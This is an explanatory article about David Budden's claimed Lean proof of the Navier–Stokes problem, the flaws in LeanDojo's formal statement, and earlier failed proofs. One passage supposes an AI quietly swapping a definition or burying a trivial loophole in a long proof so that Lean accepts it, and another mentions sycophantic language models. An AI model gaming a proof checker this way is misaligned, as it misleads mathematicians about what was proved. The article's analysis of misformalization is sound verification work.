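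The comment doesn't name the quantities in Budden's file, so he may have meant ones such as the fluid's total kinetic energy or top speed over time. These really are functions from ℝ to ℝ, and many arguments about regularity track one of them. But a definition of a solution that contains only such quantities leaves out the velocity field, and nothing in it would require the numbers to come from a fluid.

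Either way, the fault is fatal to `ns-lite.lean`. A broken proof can be fixed without changing the theorem, but here the author would have to replace the definition and then every statement and proof that used it. The creator of the market *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* also ranked stating the wrong problem above an incomplete proof, because it meant that the author hadn't attempted the real challenge. The comment is weaker evidence about Budden's other files. The commenter was only guessing that the post they had found was the one linking to `ns-lite.lean`, and nobody describes the types in the file that later compiled.

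### The sup norm and the L2 norm

Rute also thought that, in the file that did compile, Budden had used "the sup norm when he meant to use the L2 norm". Both norms measure size. The sup norm takes the largest value, while the L2 norm adds up the squares and takes the square root. Rute may have meant the length of a single velocity vector or the size of a whole flow, and how serious the error is depends on which he meant.

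For a single vector the difference is small. Take a velocity with components 1, 2 and 2. Its sup norm is 2, the largest component, and its L2 norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, its length in the ordinary sense. In Mathlib the choice depends on the type:

```lean
#check ‖(![1, 2, 2] : Fin 3 → ℝ)‖   -- sup norm: equals 2
#check ‖!₂[(1 : ℝ), 2, 2]‖          -- L2 norm: equals 3
```

In three dimensions, a vector's L2 norm is between 1 and √3 times its sup norm, so a velocity that stays bounded in one norm stays bounded in the other, and only the constants change. But some exact formulas fail, such as the standard equation for energy loss through friction, which requires |u|² to be the sum of the squared components and is wrong if |u| is only the largest component in absolute value. An author can fix this by switching to the Euclidean type and correcting the proofs that relied on the old one.

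For a whole flow, the sup norm is the highest speed anywhere in the fluid, while the L2 norm is the square root of ∫ |u|² dx and so measures the kinetic energy. Suppose fluid moves at speed 1/r inside a region about r across, with hardly any motion elsewhere. The region's volume is roughly r³, so the integral is roughly (1/r)² × r³ = r.

| Width of the region r | Highest speed (sup norm) | ∫ \|u\|² dx (square of the L2 norm) |
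|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

As the region shrinks, the speed grows without limit while the energy approaches zero. The energy of an unforced flow is easy to bound because friction only removes energy. A bound on the highest speed would give global regularity. An author who mistook the energy bound for a speed bound could seem to have solved the problem. But OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow whose velocity becomes unbounded in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

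Rute probably meant the length of a vector, in which case the fault is minor. It is easy to use the wrong norm for a vector in Lean, where the sup norm is the default for three bare numbers. The same mistake is less likely with a function on all of space, because Mathlib has no such default and an author has to choose a special type or write out the maximum or the integral. Rute also made the point in brackets, with a "FWIW", which would be an odd way to report a mistake at the centre of the problem. The `WithLp` errors in Budden's later work also suggest that he was mixing the two kinds of vector. Checking the file could settle the question, but neither discussion quotes the relevant definition.

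### What the compiling file left out

The file that compiled contained only basic results, and according to Olšák, Budden said so. It may have been sound as a collection of small lemmas, but it was too incomplete to support his larger claim of a Navier–Stokes proof.

A proof of regularity for an unforced flow could take three steps:

1. Every smooth initial velocity has a smooth solution for a short time.
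2. The solution continues for as long as its speed stays bounded.
3. The speed does stay bounded up to any finite time, whatever the initial velocity.

Mathematicians had proved the first two on paper long before 2025, and putting them into Lean would have been useful work. The problem is with the third, because no one who read Budden's files describes an attempt to prove it. The closest thing in their accounts is Rute's complaint about circular assumptions.

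A proof of breakdown would need a different argument, one that constructs a particular flow and shows that it breaks down. OpenAI's proof takes about a hundred pages to build such a flow and correct its errors before it reaches the section on breakdown in whole space. No one has reported anything like that in Budden's files either, and Rute noted that none of Budden's code seemed very complicated.

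Budden never made public a chain of reasoning that led from Fefferman's conditions to one of the four statements. His critics therefore could not point to a faulty step, such as an estimate that fails or a forgotten case, as mathematicians usually do when they refute a serious attempt at a famous problem. They could show that a file did not run, that it assumed too much or that it described the wrong objects. If he had a mathematical idea of his own for the third step, or for a flow that breaks down, it was not in the files they described.

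## Was the formal statement he meant to prove the right one?

The formal statement was not the right one. According to Tomas Skrivan, Budden said he was using a Lean version of the problem from LeanDojo, a research group that applies machine learning to theorem proving in Lean. On 2 January 2026, Skrivan and Mirek Olšák showed in Freeman's thread that this statement was false for reasons unrelated to fluids, so it could not be proved.

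Budden did not write the statement, and he had some reason to trust it. On 28 December Rute had named LeanDojo's collection as one of two that came close to providing standard targets for Lean proofs of open problems, though he warned that such targets could be misformalized. Rute later described Elliot Glazer as "pushing for" its use. Glazer replied that he had said on Twitter that the LeanDojo versions needed more scrutiny.

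It is also unclear how far Budden got with the statement. The file `ns-lite.lean` had its own definition of a solution, and no account of his files mentions LeanDojo's definitions.

### How LeanDojo stated the problem

With shorter variable names, the final definition in January 2026 was:

```lean
def MillenniumProblemStatement : Prop :=
  (∀ p : MillenniumProblem, ExistenceOfSmoothSolution p) ∨
  (∃ p : MillenniumProblem, BreakdownOfSmoothSolution p)
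```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ∨ means "or". A `MillenniumProblem` is a record of the data for one flow, such as its viscosity and initial velocity. The part before the "or" is meant to express regularity, that every flow has a smooth solution for all time, and the part after it breakdown, that some flow does not. Proving either part proves the whole statement.

Both halves rely on another record, `SmoothSolution`, which describes a candidate solution. It contains a velocity, a pressure, a lifespan T and a domain, which is the set of points in space and time where the equations have to hold. `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution` requires a solution whose lifespan is infinite. Nobody in the thread quoted the definition of `BreakdownOfSmoothSolution`, but Olšák's refutation shows that it required, roughly, a solution with a finite lifespan that no other solution exceeds.

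This is a sensible plan, and the mistakes are in how LeanDojo carried it out. A much simpler equation is enough to show them. Let v be a single number that changes over time, with v = 1 at the start and

v′ = v².

The solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. So the correct answer for this equation is breakdown. Here is an invented Lean version of the question, built the way LeanDojo built its version of Navier–Stokes:

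```lean
import Mathlib

structure Solution where
  v : ℝ → ℝ
  T : ℝ                                  -- lifespan
  domain : Set ℝ := {t | 0 ≤ t ∧ t < T}  -- where the equation holds
  start : v 0 = 1
  smooth : ∀ t ∈ domain, DifferentiableAt ℝ v t
  equation : ∀ t ∈ domain, deriv v t = v t ^ 2

def LastsForever : Prop :=
  ∃ s : Solution, (s.T : WithTop ℝ) = ⊤

def BreaksDown : Prop :=
  ∃ s : Solution, ∀ r : Solution, r.T ≤ s.T
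```

`LastsForever` should be false and `BreaksDown` should be true. With these definitions, Lean can prove that both are false.

### A real number that has to be infinite

Skrivan noticed the problem with the lifespan while reading the repository. LeanDojo had declared T to be a real number, but the condition for existence compares T with ⊤, a symbol for infinity. Mathlib's type `WithTop ℝ` consists of the real numbers and one extra element, ⊤. When someone compares a real number with ⊤, Lean first converts the number to this larger type. The comparison then compiles, but it is never true because ⊤ is not a real number.

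```lean
theorem never_forever : ¬ LastsForever := by
  rintro ⟨s, h⟩                -- suppose s has infinite lifespan
  exact WithTop.coe_ne_top h   -- but no real number equals ⊤
```

LeanDojo's definition gave the right answer for v′ = v², but for the wrong reason. For Navier–Stokes, it gave a wrong answer even in the easiest case. A fluid that starts at rest, with no force on it, stays at rest forever. Its velocity is zero everywhere, which is a smooth solution for all time, but the definition did not count it as one.

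About 75 minutes after Skrivan's message, Olšák posted a Lean proof that `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution` fails for every problem. He had downloaded the repository and confirmed that the proof compiled. The proof used four commands, ending with `simp`, Lean's general-purpose simplifier. Eric Wieser later suggested replacing all four with `nofun`, which tells Lean that an assumption is impossible in every case. Olšák called the result "a sign that there is something really wrong about the formal statement" and did not think it counted as a solution to anything.

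### A domain anyone can empty

The problem with the domain comes from a feature of Lean that is easy to misread. In a record, `:=` after a field gives it a default value, which Lean fills in if the author leaves the field out. It does not stop the author from choosing something else:

```lean
structure Square where
  side : ℕ
  area : ℕ := side * side

def strange : Square := { side := 3, area := 100 }
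```

This compiles, and `strange` is a square with side 3 and area 100. LeanDojo's default domain was the set of all points with time between 0 and T, as one would want. But anyone who constructs a solution can replace it with the empty set. A condition on every point of the empty set is true because there is no point where it could fail, so the fluid's velocity then doesn't have to satisfy the equations anywhere.

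Skrivan saw that this also rules out breakdown. For any solution that supposedly lasts as long as possible, a copy with an empty domain and a lifespan longer by 1 still counts as a solution.

```lean
theorem never_breaks : ¬ BreaksDown := by
  rintro ⟨s, h⟩             -- suppose no solution outlasts s
  have bad : s.T + 1 ≤ s.T := h { s with
    T := s.T + 1
    domain := ∅
    smooth := by simp
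    equation := by simp }
  linarith                  -- s.T + 1 ≤ s.T is impossible
```

The expression `s with` copies the solution `s` and changes only the listed fields. The velocity stays the same, so the copy still starts at v = 1. In this example, Lean has certified that the solution of v′ = v² never breaks down, although it becomes infinite at t = 1.

Olšák posted the same argument for LeanDojo's definitions 17 minutes after Skrivan suggested it, and less than three hours after Skrivan first raised doubts about the repository. Olšák's version uses `simp` to deal with four conditions: the main equation, incompressibility, smoothness of the velocity, and smoothness of the pressure.

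### Why no honest proof could have compiled

Together the two refutations make the whole statement false. The breakdown half fails because no flow satisfies `BreakdownOfSmoothSolution`. The regularity half claims that every flow satisfies `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution`. No flow does, and at least one flow exists, the fluid at rest, so this half fails too. The example is needed because a claim about every member of an empty collection is true, just as the conditions on an empty domain are.

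The result is odd because the statement should, if anything, have been too easy to prove. If breakdown meant exactly that no smooth solution exists for all time, the statement would be that either every flow has such a solution or some flow does not. Olšák pointed out that this is a tautology. It follows from the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false.

The table shows the result of fixing either fault or both, assuming the rest of the definitions are correct. "Open" means unsolved as of January 2026.

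| Can T be infinite? | Is the domain fixed? | Regularity half | Breakdown half | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | false | false | false |
| no | yes | false | open | true only if breakdown is |
| yes | no | trivially true | false | trivially true |
| yes | yes | open | open | provable without settling either half |

LeanDojo's version was in the top row. Olšák briefly considered the case in the next row, where the regularity half is false and the breakdown half is sound. He noted that proving or disproving such a statement would amount to solving the real problem, "even though phrased in a very weird way". He also expected, correctly, that there were more faults. Skrivan then showed that an empty domain also rules out breakdown.

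Even a correct proof of regularity, with every step translated into Lean, would have failed against this target. The proof would give a smooth velocity for all time, which would have to be entered as a `SmoothSolution` with infinite lifespan. Lean would reject this because T has to be a real number. Proving that for each real number T there is a solution lasting until T would not satisfy the definition. A correct proof of breakdown would fail as well, because a copy of the constructed flow with an empty domain would outlast the original. No proof of either result could therefore have compiled without `sorry`, an inconsistent axiom or a bug in Lean.

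Between the two refutations, Skrivan raised the worry that Budden might post a long, complicated proof that compiled because an AI had discovered the "simple hack" and hidden it in the middle, which would give Lean a bad image. This could not happen with the exact LeanDojo statement, because its faults made it impossible to prove rather than easy. The argument about the empty domain, posted within the hour, established this.

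But the danger was real for statements close to that one. An AI that kept failing at the last step might change the type of T from `ℝ` to `WithTop ℝ`. This correctly fixes the lifespan, but it makes regularity trivial if the domain can still be changed. One can keep the velocity at its initial value forever, set T to infinity and make the domain empty. Lean would then accept a "proof of regularity" a few lines long, and an author could surround it with thousands of lines of real mathematics.

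An AI could also leave the definitions alone and prove only that the regularity half, which says every flow stays smooth, is false. In ordinary mathematics, that would mean some flow breaks down, so a reader who did not know about the faulty lifespan could mistake Olšák's four commands for a proof of blow-up. Comparator would reject both tricks if the original statement were the challenge, because neither proves that statement.

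Rute was not worried about such tricks in a proof of a Millennium problem. He expected the Lean community to examine any such proof quickly and reduce it either to interesting mathematics or to "trivial broken Lean". The speed of the two refutations supports his expectation, although Skrivan and Olšák had only a short set of definitions to read, and Skrivan had seen the repository before.

### What Olšák's "solution" proves

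Shortly after midnight, Olšák posted a file named `MilleniumSolution.lean`, which he described as his full Lean solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. He advised readers to forget about Budden and invest in his own AI company, "if I had one". The archived thread preserves the file's name but not its contents.

Because of the two refutations, such a file can prove the negation of `MillenniumProblemStatement`. Read as mathematics, the negation would mean that not every flow stays smooth and also that no flow breaks down. These claims contradict each other, so the file proves nothing about fluids. It can still settle the formal statement without `sorry` or an extra axiom.

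Olšák later said he had written it mostly for fun and deliberately not marked it as a joke. Wieser put shortened versions of the proofs in a public repository called `navier-stokes-misformalization`, where Olšák planned to explain which mistakes the proofs exploit.

### The warnings of March 2025

Lean experts had pointed out most of these problems nine months earlier. In March 2025 Robert Joseph announced the LeanDojo repository on the Lean forum (Joseph 2025, *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*) and asked readers to report inaccuracies. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, replied within two hours with two objections to the Navier–Stokes file.

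One problem was the order of the quantifiers, "every" and "some". Joseph's original statement was that any given flow either has a smooth solution or breaks down. Someone could prove this for each flow without learning whether any flow breaks down. Morrison explained that the choice had to be between a smooth solution for all initial conditions and a breakdown for some initial condition. Joseph made this change the next day, producing the two-part statement that Olšák quoted in January.

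Mario Carneiro, another Lean expert, immediately asked whether even the corrected version was trivial by excluded middle. Morrison agreed, and said one has to pick a side to win the prize. Johan Commelin accepted Joseph's new version on the condition that any proof start with `Or.inl` or `Or.inr`, Lean's names for proving the left or the right side of an "or". A person reading the proof can check this, but the condition is not part of the formal statement, so Lean does not enforce it. If the definitions on both sides were sound, a proof by excluded middle would have passed Lean's checks without showing which side was true.

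Morrison also objected to a default value. The record for a problem had a field called `nse` for the equations, including the viscosity, the force and the initial velocity, but the intended equations were only the field's default value. Joseph at first thought Morrison was objecting to the values he had chosen, a viscosity of 1 and a force of zero, and proposed to allow any viscosity and any suitable force. Morrison explained that someone could override a default with "anything they want", and Joseph promised to change it.

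The more general force would also have made the regularity half of LeanDojo's statement too strong. Fefferman asks for regularity only when the force is zero, but both halves of LeanDojo's statement covered the same set of problems. If that set included forced flows, the regularity half would have required them all to stay smooth too. A correct proof of Fefferman's statement A would then not have been enough to prove that half, even with the lifespan and domain fixed.

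On 18 March 2025, Skrivan gave the domain as another example of the same mistake, writing that "you can claim $1M by setting domain to an empty set". He also told Joseph that default values do not work like definitions. Joseph asked for the best way to fix this, but nobody in the thread answered him. The two standard fixes are to remove the domain from the record and define it from T, so that nobody can choose it separately, or to add a field requiring a proof that the domain is the intended one. Neither change had been made by January, when Olšák found an "alleged fix" in the repository's history that had not helped much.

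Glazer objected to how the repository was presented to outsiders. An early description, LeanDojo's *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems in Lean4*, gives the whole-space version of Navier–Stokes five stars out of five. On 3 January Glazer called this rating "quite irresponsible", given how little scrutiny the statement had received.

Joseph used the stars to rate how completely he had written out the definitions needed to state each problem, and he said the ratings assumed those definitions were correct. He was open about the uncertainty when he released the project, writing that he was not a mathematician, that there might be inaccuracies, and that he had asked friends who work on differential equations to verify the Navier–Stokes file. Glazer's criticism is stronger for the months that followed, because by then two experts had told Joseph about the default values, and anyone who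 saw five stars would reasonably have thought the statement was ready to use.

### A new statement

On 3 January, Rute proposed reporting the error to LeanDojo and writing a correct version for Mathlib or Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean. Olšák was unsure what to report. He and Skrivan had found three flaws before looking at the deeper mathematics, and he feared that experts would have to rewrite the whole thing. He opened an issue anyway. According to the history in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, LeanDojo closed the empty-domain loophole in April 2026. It removed the "or" in June, restored it in July and removed it again in September.

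Skrivan had meanwhile drafted a replacement for Formal Conjectures, which he posted on the afternoon of 3 January. The draft avoided LeanDojo's two faults by having no lifespan and no adjustable domain. In it, a solution is a velocity and a pressure that satisfy the conditions at all later times, and breakdown means that no such solution exists. Fefferman words it the same way.

The draft had a serious gap of its own, which nobody in the thread mentioned. Skrivan required the initial velocity to be smooth and to die away at large distances, but not to be divergence-free. Consider the initial velocity

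u₀(x) = (e^(−|x|²), 0, 0), with divergence ∇ · u₀ = −2x₁ e^(−|x|²).

This initial velocity is smooth and dies away fast enough, but its divergence is nonzero wherever x₁ ≠ 0. A solution must have zero divergence at every later time and be smooth right up to the start, so its divergence would have to be zero at the start too. So no solution exists with this initial velocity, whatever the force. Under the draft, breakdown could therefore be proved in a few lines, and regularity was false.

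Google DeepMind's Lean version, now in the collection, requires a divergence-free initial velocity and corrects the condition on the force. Skrivan's draft limited only how the force varies in space, while Fefferman's condition limits how it varies in space and time together.

Skrivan didn't know how to express in Lean that a solver should prove either regularity or breakdown, because joining the two with "or" would bring back the tautology. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Formal Conjectures, suggested what was then the collection's usual format for yes-or-no questions. Whoever states the problem writes `answer(sorry) ↔ P`, and the solver replaces `sorry` with `True` or `False` and proves that the answer is right.

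No single question of this kind covers the prize problem, because A and C could both be true. Proving either one would solve the prize problem but leave open whether the other is true. After checking the official text, Skrivan decided to write the four statements separately, and Olšák agreed that they should be four conjectures without an answer to fill in. Skrivan submitted his contribution that evening. The version in the collection also has a separate theorem for each of A, B, C and D, so a solver has to choose which one to prove.

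It also includes small facts that test the definitions, for example that a constant velocity has zero divergence. Wieser had suggested the more ambitious test of adding the known partial results from Fefferman's text. He argued that an AI would probably prove those long before the main problem, and would be likely to expose errors in the definitions along the way. Skrivan left this to others.

The paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes how the project looks for such errors. People with expertise in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, the statement is usually wrong. A prover would very likely have caught LeanDojo's faulty lifespan, since one command is enough to refute it.

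The project had fixed 291 misformalizations by the time of the paper. In 140 of them, the author had misrepresented the source, for instance by using the wrong quantifier or omitting a condition. Joseph's first version and Skrivan's draft had this kind of error. In another 103, the author had overlooked how Lean treats a type or an operation, as with the lifespan that could not be infinite. Some errors still get past review. Dillies admitted in January to having merged wrong statements just the week before, and a later audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. OpenAI nevertheless used the collection's new Navier–Stokes statement in its Lean proof of C and D, published in September 2026, and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

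## Why did mathematicians think the chance of progress was negligible?

Kevin Buzzard dismissed Budden's claim because of the state of Budden's first file, about two weeks before Skrivan and Olšák refuted the LeanDojo statement. Specialists also knew how hard the problem is and how many earlier proofs had failed. Budden's past at DeepMind initially counted in his favour, though it should hardly have mattered.

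### The first file as evidence

In Freeman's thread Buzzard wrote that the affair "fell apart within a few hours". The broken file Budden posted is strong evidence that he had no finished Lean proof, because it would have made little sense to post it if he had a file that ran. It is much weaker evidence that he had no proof on paper, because someone with a correct argument and no experience of Lean could easily produce a file full of errors.

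But nobody reports seeing a proof on paper either, and by late 2025 AI had made it easier to translate a written proof into Lean. On 28 December Rute wrote that mathematicians, including some who barely knew Lean, were finding that AI-written code often worked for translating their proofs. A Navier–Stokes proof would be harder to translate than most, since Mathlib lacked much of the theory. Still, an author with a complete argument should have been able to get a substantial part of it to compile.

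An AI's assurance that the mathematics was right would not have made the claim much more credible. In the same discussion, Buzzard warned, without naming Budden, that people believe language models "taught to be sycophantic", meaning trained to agree with the user.

### Small, fast flows are cheap

The difficulty of the problem is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anything Budden posted. Much of it comes from a short calculation. Take a solution u of the unforced equations with pressure p, choose a number λ, and define

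u_λ(x, t) = λ u(λx, λ²t) and p_λ(x, t) = λ² p(λx, λ²t).

For λ = 1000 this is a copy of the original flow that is a thousand times smaller, moves a thousand times faster and goes through its whole history in a millionth of the time. It is also a solution, with the same viscosity. Each derivative in space brings out a factor λ and each derivative in time a factor λ², so every term in the first equation is multiplied by the same factor:

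- ∂u/∂t becomes λ · λ² = λ³ times as large
- (u · ∇)u becomes λ · λ · λ = λ³ times as large
- νΔu becomes λ · λ² = λ³ times as large
- ∇p becomes λ² · λ = λ³ times as large

The energy behaves differently. Squaring the speed gives a factor λ², but the copy fills only 1/λ³ of the volume, so

∫ |u_λ|² dx = λ² · λ⁻³ ∫ |u|² dx = (1/λ) ∫ |u|² dx.

| Quantity | Original | Copy with λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
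| Width | 1 | 1/1000 |
| Duration | 1 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Highest speed | 1 | 1000 |
| Kinetic energy | 1 | 1/1000 |
| Total energy lost to friction | 1 | 1/1000 |
| ∫ \|u\|³ dx | 1 | 1 |

The known bounds that hold for flows of any size are on the two energies in the table. Without a force, the kinetic energy at any moment plus the energy lost to friction so far equals the kinetic energy at the start. A smaller, faster version of a flow has less of both energies, so neither bound rules out a flow concentrating.

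Suppose a flow could use a thousandth of its energy to build the copy with λ = 1000, and each copy then did the same. If the first stage takes one second, the next takes a millionth of a second, and the one after that a millionth of a millionth of a second. Infinitely many stages would be over in about 1.000001 seconds, and the speed would have grown without limit. This is consistent with the energy law, but the hard question is whether the equations allow it.

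Friction gets stronger at small scales, but so does the term (u · ∇)u, which moves the fluid around. The ratio of this term to friction is roughly the speed times the width, divided by the viscosity, and it stays the same along the chain of copies. If the fluid could concentrate all its energy in a region of width r, its speed would be about r^(−3/2) and the ratio would grow like r^(−1/2) as r shrank. At a width of one ten-thousandth, friction would be a hundred times weaker relative to this term than at width 1.

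In two dimensions the same calculation gives λ² · λ⁻² = 1, so the small copy has as much energy as the original. This is largely why the two-dimensional problem is so much easier. Leray ruled out blow-up in the plane, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya ruled it out in bounded regions, according to *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025). That paper, from the month before Budden's claim, still lists the question as open in three dimensions.

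The quantity in the last row of the table doesn't change with scale. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that a flow stays smooth as long as ∫ |u|³ dx stays bounded. *Quantitative bounds for critically bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (Tao, 2019) turned this into explicit estimates, with bounds on smoothness that grow like a triple exponential. Nobody knew how to bound that integral from the initial velocity alone. Grujić describes a "scaling gap" between the conditions that guarantee smoothness, which are at best unchanged by scaling, and the proved bounds, which remain at the level of the energy.

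A serious attempt to prove regularity would therefore need to close this gap, for instance with a new bound on a quantity that does not shrink when the flow is scaled down.

### Tao's averaged equation

The scaling argument is a heuristic. It makes energy methods look hopeless without proving that they are. Tao came close to a proof with *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014). He set the viscosity to 1 and wrote the unforced equations as

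∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u),

where B(u, u) combines the term −(u · ∇)u with the effect of the pressure. The energy law follows from a single fact about B,

∫ B(u, u) · u dx = 0,

which means that the fluid can move energy from place to place but can't create it. Tao then replaced B with an average. He rotated the flow, stretched it by a limited amount and filtered its frequencies, put the result into B, and averaged over many choices of rotation, stretching and filter. An average of terms that all satisfy an estimate satisfies it too, perhaps with a larger constant. So the new equation inherits nearly all the standard estimates, and he chose the average so that it kept the energy law as well. He proved that some smooth, decaying initial velocity has no solution of this new equation for all time.

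The construction grew out of an earlier model by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović. They replaced the fluid with a list of numbers Xₙ, where Xₙ²/2 is the energy at the n-th scale and a larger n means smaller eddies. With a fixed number a > 1, a version of their model is

dXₙ/dt = −a^(4n/5) Xₙ + a^(n−1) Xₙ₋₁² − aⁿ Xₙ Xₙ₊₁.

The first term is friction, the second is the energy supplied by the next larger scale, and the third is the energy lost to the next smaller one. Friction removes energy fast enough to prevent a blowup, even though aⁿ grows faster than a^(4n/5). This is because each scale starts passing energy on before it has received its full share, which spreads the energy thinly over many scales. Mathematicians have proved that, for at least one choice of a, this model never blows up from starting values that are not negative.

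Tao needed a delay, so he used four numbers at each scale instead of one and connected them like parts of an electrical circuit. A "pump" moves energy from one number to another, an "amplifier" uses one number to make another grow exponentially, and a "rotor" uses one to swap energy between two others. Together they hold the energy at one scale for a while, then release nearly all of it at once to the next scale. The averaging let him keep the interactions that make up this circuit and suppress those that would disturb it.

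Any proof of regularity that uses only the energy law and the standard estimates must contain a mistake, because the same proof would apply to the averaged equation, where the conclusion is false. A referee can reject such a proof without finding the mistake. A sound proof has to use some property of the true B that the averaged version lacks.

Tao called the barrier significant but not impenetrable. The theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, for instance, uses a more detailed property of the equations, and he did not see how to extend the theorem to the averaged version. The barrier also doesn't apply to proofs of breakdown. Tao suggested trying to build a similar machine out of the real equations. In June 2025, Rute remarked in the forum thread *DeepMind and Navier Stokes* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Lean might be useful for tracking the machine's components and error bounds.

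Budden needed an idea that gets past Tao's barrier if he meant to prove regularity, or a construction if he meant to prove breakdown. His readers reported neither. A proof of regularity would also have contradicted what many specialists expected. *Finite-time blowup* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, says its author had heard experts call a counterexample the right way to bet for years. By September 2026, Tao had written in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on his blog What's new, that most people expected blow-up even without a force.

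The problem's difficulty shows only that success was unlikely before anyone looked at the files. A correct proof would have seemed just as unlikely on the day it appeared, so the difficulty can't replace reading them.

### Earlier proofs by professionals

In 2014, Scientific American's *A Fluid New Path in Grand Math Challenge*, reprinted from Quanta Magazine, reported that purported proofs of global regularity surfaced "every few months" and that each so far had a fatal flaw. If one appeared every four months from 2000 to 2025, about 75 failed and none succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb for such a record, gives the next claim a 1 in 77 chance of being right, or a little over 1%. The estimate is crude because it treats a stranger's claim and an expert's as equally likely to be right, though professionals wrote some of the failed proofs too.

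Penny Smith, a mathematician at Lehigh University, posted *Immortal Smooth Solution of the Three Space Dimensional Navier-Stokes System* (2006) on 26 September 2006 and withdrew it twelve days later because of "a serious flaw". She explained in the comments on Woit's *Navier-Stokes Equation Progress?* (2006) that she had relied on her own unpublished theorem, which compared solutions over an infinite time. The comparison held only for a time that depends on the functions being compared. An "immortal" solution has to last forever, so the paper no longer proved its Navier–Stokes result, although she thought most of it could be saved.

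Smith had worked on the underlying papers for about ten years and on Navier–Stokes for about a month. In the same comments, the geometer Deane Yang thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find, write up and properly check a solution in less than a year. He was writing about people working by hand, and AI has since weakened his argument. It still applied to some extent to Budden, who, by Rute's account, talked of writing all the code at the last minute.

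In *Global regularity for the 3D Navier-Stokes and the 3D Euler equations*, Chae (2007) claimed even more than the prize requires, but withdrew the paper about 16 hours after submitting it, also because of a serious error.

Mukhtarbay Otelbaev of the Eurasian National University in Kazakhstan had worked on the problem on and off for 30 years. Firstpost's *Is math problem worth US $ 1 million solved?* (2014) reported him as saying that four colleagues agreed with his proof, though few specialists elsewhere could read the Russian text. He had rewritten the problem as an abstract equation,

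v + L(v, v) = f,

in which L stands for the interaction of the fluid with itself. His main theorem covered every L that satisfies four listed conditions. It said that a weak bound on v, of the kind Leray's weak solutions provide, implies a strong bound that depends on the size of f. The strong bound would have given regularity.

The theorem was false. According to the University of Warwick's *3D Navier-Stokes equations*, a page on the proof, someone using the name "sup" posted a counterexample on a Russian forum, made up of elements whose weak size stays constant while their strong size keeps growing. The page also identifies the mistake: an inequality on page 56 contains an extra factor and does not follow from the one before it. Another forum user, KrgUser, asked Otelbaev about the counterexample and relayed his answer that it was correct, along with an extra condition meant to repair the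 theorem. Tao then found a simpler counterexample that also applied to the repaired version.

Otelbaev knew that the energy law was not enough. In *Examples of Equations of Navier–Stokes Type Not Strongly Solvable in the Large* (2011), he had constructed abstract equations that obey a similar law but still lack strong solutions. His proof nevertheless treated the interaction abstractly. Tao's barrier, published weeks after the press reports, makes this type of strategy very doubtful.

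In *Global-in-Time solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations*, Jennings (2020) claimed that smooth solutions exist for all time without a force, and withdrew the paper only in August 2026, after six and a half years and several revisions. A doubtful claim may go unrefuted simply because few people have read it.

Smith, Chae and Otelbaev all released complete papers, so they or others could find the faulty step in each, and they accepted the correction. By contrast, Budden had released nothing by early January that a specialist could check from beginning to end.

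### Claims written in Lean

Lean had not clearly improved on this record, even though a file that compiles against the right statement needs no referee to check the proof. Two claims about famous problems earlier in 2025 had resembled Budden's first files.

In April, Logan (2025) presented a project of more than a thousand lines in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He said it compiled fully and contained no `sorry`. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function, zeta, lie on a single line. David Loeffler, a number theorist who contributes to Mathlib, found that the final "proof" was only a definition. It stated that certain points on the line were zeros but did not rule out zeros elsewhere, and the code before it was full of axioms. A definition on line 30 of the file took a derivative in a setting where Mathlib has never allowed one, so he concluded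 that the file could not have compiled with any version of Mathlib.

Logan thanked his critics, said he had never meant to mislead anyone, and posted revisions. One of them contained this theorem:

```lean
theorem zeta_resonator_proves_RH : True := by trivial
```

It compiles, but the statement after the colon is just `True`, and the name before it has no effect on what Lean checks.

In a July forum post, *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (2025) asked about a 140-line Lean file that someone else had written. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The file's author had forgotten to exclude zero, which stays at zero forever, so the statement in the file was false. After forum members repaired the imports, Lean still reported 32 errors, and the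 first calculation in the proof required 2 to be at most 3/2.

Experts took minutes to reject the Collatz file and a few hours to find the main faults in Logan's first version. Ruben Van de Velde saw this as progress. He wrote that people used to post obscure PDFs that someone had to read, and "now you can just point out that the code doesn't compile".

Readers who remembered these cases would have recognised the same kinds of fault in Budden's first releases. The resemblance is good evidence about how the files were made, but it is poor evidence about whether the author had an idea that wasn't in them. Two cases are also too few to estimate a success rate, and people rarely start forum threads about honest projects that fail to compile.

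### The DeepMind connection

The main reason to take Budden's claim more seriously than Logan's or the Collatz file was that he had worked at DeepMind, which had raised expectations about Navier–Stokes. According to *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, predicted in January 2025 that the problem would be solved within a year to a year and a half. In June the newspaper El País reported that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano was working on it with a DeepMind team. When Budden made his announcement six months later, people could reasonably wonder whether he knew of progress there.

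Three facts count against this, beginning with the absence of Budden's name from the paper that DeepMind and its collaborators published in September 2025.

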